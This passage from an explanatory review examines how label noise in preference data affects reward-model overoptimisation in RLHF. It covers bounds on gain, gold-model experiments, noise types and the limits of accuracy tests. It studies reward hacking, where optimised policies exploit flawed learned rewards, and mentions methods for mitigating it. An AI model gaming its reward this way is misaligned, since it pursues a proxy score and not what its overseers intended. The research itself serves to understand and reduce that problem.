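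Coste and colleagues added noise partly for realism and partly because overoptimisation was difficult to observe without it at the values of n their compute allowed, as they report in an appendix on reproducing the 2022 curves. Generating and scoring 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of GPU time. Adding noise to make a problem visible is reasonable when testing a remedy, but the size of the remedy's benefit then depends on the noise level.

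Random flips are also a favourable test for an ensemble, because a consistent bias in the labels would tend to make the models share the same errors. If all five models give a bad response a 10, the mean and the lowest score are both 10, and there is no variance to subtract.

### How much the number of labels helps

Aouad and colleagues asked in September 2026 how the best achievable gain grows with the number of comparisons. Their answer depends on M, the number of comparisons, and K, the KL budget. They assume that true utilities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that a fraction p of all possible responses is relevant to any given prompt. They then prove that

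gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

This limit is the same for perfect and Boltzmann-noisy labels, because the proof doesn't depend on their accuracy. The KL budget limits how strongly a policy can favour good responses, however much information it has about them. Separately, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about N = 2pM are relevant to the prompt. At best, the policy chooses the best of these, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ × √(2 log N) above average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit the gain to 3.6σ.

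The limit would also hold if someone revealed the exact utility of every response in the data, or if every label were a coin toss. An equal upper limit is therefore no evidence that noise is harmless. That evidence has to come from the other half of the theorem, which guarantees that for a suitable choice of comparisons and learned reward

gain ≥ c × σ × √(min(K, log(p√(2M)))),

provided that p√(2M) is at least 4. With perfect labels, c is a fixed number. With noisy labels, it depends on how large the noise is relative to σ.

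The proof uses about √(2M) responses and compares every pair of them once. With M = 300,000 comparisons, that is 774 responses, each compared with the 773 others. Perfect labels give their exact order. With noisy labels, the proof ranks each response by its share of wins, and most of the noise averages out over 773 comparisons. The remaining mistakes are mostly between responses of nearly equal utility, so little utility is lost. With few comparisons the loss is larger, so the guaranteed constant is different. As M and K grow, the guarantees for perfect and noisy labels approach the same value.

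### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and trained ten reward models of each kind on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 on new prompts and recorded the highest true utility. In the noisy version, Bradley-Terry sampling changed 33.6% of the labels.

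They then fitted the peak gain with a constant plus a multiple of √(log M). The table gives R², the share of variation explained, for best-of-n sampling:

| Size of reward model | Perfect labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.989 | 0.963 |
| 4 billion | 0.972 | Not tested |

The gain thus followed the same kind of curve with noisy labels, though slightly less closely. This curve rises very slowly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only 40%.

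The evidence for the exact formula is weaker than the high R² suggests, because log M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, with an R² of 0.990 for perfect labels and 0.954 for noisy ones. However, the data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

In the experiment, unlike in the proof, each response appeared in only one pair, so its errors could not average out over hundreds of opponents. The reward model had to learn from similar responses instead. The theorem alone did not guarantee that the trend would hold under these conditions, so it is encouraging that it did.

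### The type of error and the rate of error

The 2026 study used Boltzmann noise, while *AlpacaFarm* and Coste and colleagues used flips. Boltzmann errors fall mostly on close pairs, where a mistake does little harm. This could explain the different results, though less convincingly at high error rates.

Suppose utility gaps between paired responses are normally distributed. If Boltzmann noise changes 10% of labels, the average gap in mislabelled pairs is about a quarter of the overall average. If it changes 33.6%, the fraction rises to about three quarters. At that rate the rater is unsure about most pairs, and the errors look much more like random flips.

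Gao, Alon and Metzler used DPO on summaries and dialogues to test flips, Boltzmann errors, and errors from adding normally distributed noise to each gold score before comparing the scores. At equal error rates, the three types did similar harm. Below a 30% error rate, raising the rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat the starting model in more than half of comparisons.

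The type of error did affect which remedy worked. Removing the pairs where the gold model's confidence was lowest helped with Boltzmann errors and noisy scores, even when it discarded over half the data. It did not help with flips, which are just as common among clear pairs. A developer with human labels would not have the gold model's confidence to filter by, so the benefit in practice could be smaller. A stronger KL penalty generally did not help with any of the three error types.

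These experiments measured the win rate after a fixed training procedure, so they do not show whether overoptimisation would begin at the same point with Boltzmann errors as with flips.

### Accuracy tests miss some of the damage

A reward model can remain fairly accurate on ordinary pairs while becoming much easier to exploit. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced half of their training labels with random ones, which is roughly comparable to flipping a quarter of them. Accuracy on a standard test fell moderately, from 84% to 76%. At about the same noise level, *AlpacaFarm* went from no visible overoptimisation to clear overoptimisation.

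Label noise can improve some measures of a reward model. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipping 30% of one data set's labels cut the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, and the flips lowered its confidence. This result provides little evidence about how the model would score the unusual responses that heavy optimisation selects.

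Loss on held-out pairs does not reliably predict overoptimisation either. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss are equally robust to optimisation. But of the five models that Coste and colleagues trained on perfect labels, the one with the highest loss did not overoptimise, while others with lower losses did.

A more direct test is to optimise a policy and then measure its true utility. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) did this with 15% label noise, and every training algorithm reached a lower gold reward than it had without noise. The paper's proposed method scored highest both with and without the noise.

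*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model that builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors. With 40% of labels flipped, this model was up to 16.7% more accurate than the standard one. In a separate best-of-n test, the standard model overoptimised and the new one did not. Because the first test varies only the label noise and the second only the amount of optimisation, they don't show how the two interact.

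### Reconciling the results

| Experiment | Training comparisons | Label errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 90,000 in the main tests | None | True utility rose, then fell |
| *AlpacaFarm*, one GPT-4 prompt | 10,000 | Few | No fall seen |
| *AlpacaFarm*, noisy pool | 10,000 | 25% flips and varied raters | Clear fall |
| Coste and colleagues | 46,000 in the main tests | None or 25% flips | Fall easier to see with flips |
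| Aouad and colleagues | 600 to 300,000 | None or 33.6% Boltzmann errors | Similar growth in peak gain |

The 2022 formula helps explain why true utility fell in some experiments with perfect labels but not in others. Suppose a is 1, and b is 0.15 with perfect labels and 0.25 with noisy ones. True utility peaks at n ≈ 180,000 with perfect labels and n ≈ 150 with noisy ones. An experimenter who stops at n = 12,500 will see a steady rise in the first case and a clear fall in the second. These values are only illustrative, but they show how noise can seem to cause overoptimisation when it has only made the fall start at a smaller n.

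The amount of data has a similar effect. As a rule of thumb, if a share e of the labels is flipped, an experimenter needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels for the same precision, or four times as many at 25% flips. By this rule, the 10,000 comparisons in *AlpacaFarm* were about as informative as 2,500 clean ones, which is close to the 2,000 below which the 2022 reward models learned almost nothing. The 46,000 in the ensemble experiments were about as informative as 11,500 clean ones. The models differ too much for an exact comparison, but the same flip rate should do less harm in a larger data set.

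Results also depend on the source of true utility. A reward model may imitate GPT-4 or another reward model more easily than it imitates a group of people. Gao and colleagues warn that synthetic results may not transfer to people because reward models have much in common with one another. If so, using a gold model as the source of true utility can make the learned reward look more robust than it would be with human raters, even at a realistic error rate.

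The 2026 result also measures something different from the others. Aouad and colleagues used the gold model to find the best n for each reward model, so their main results leave out whatever happens after the peak. R² measures how well a curve's shape fits, not its height, so it would stay the same if noise halved every gain. Noisy labels could therefore preserve the growth trend, as they found, while still lowering the gain at every data size and making the fall start earlier. A developer with only human labels has no gold model to locate the peak, so an early fall would do more harm than the peak gain suggests.
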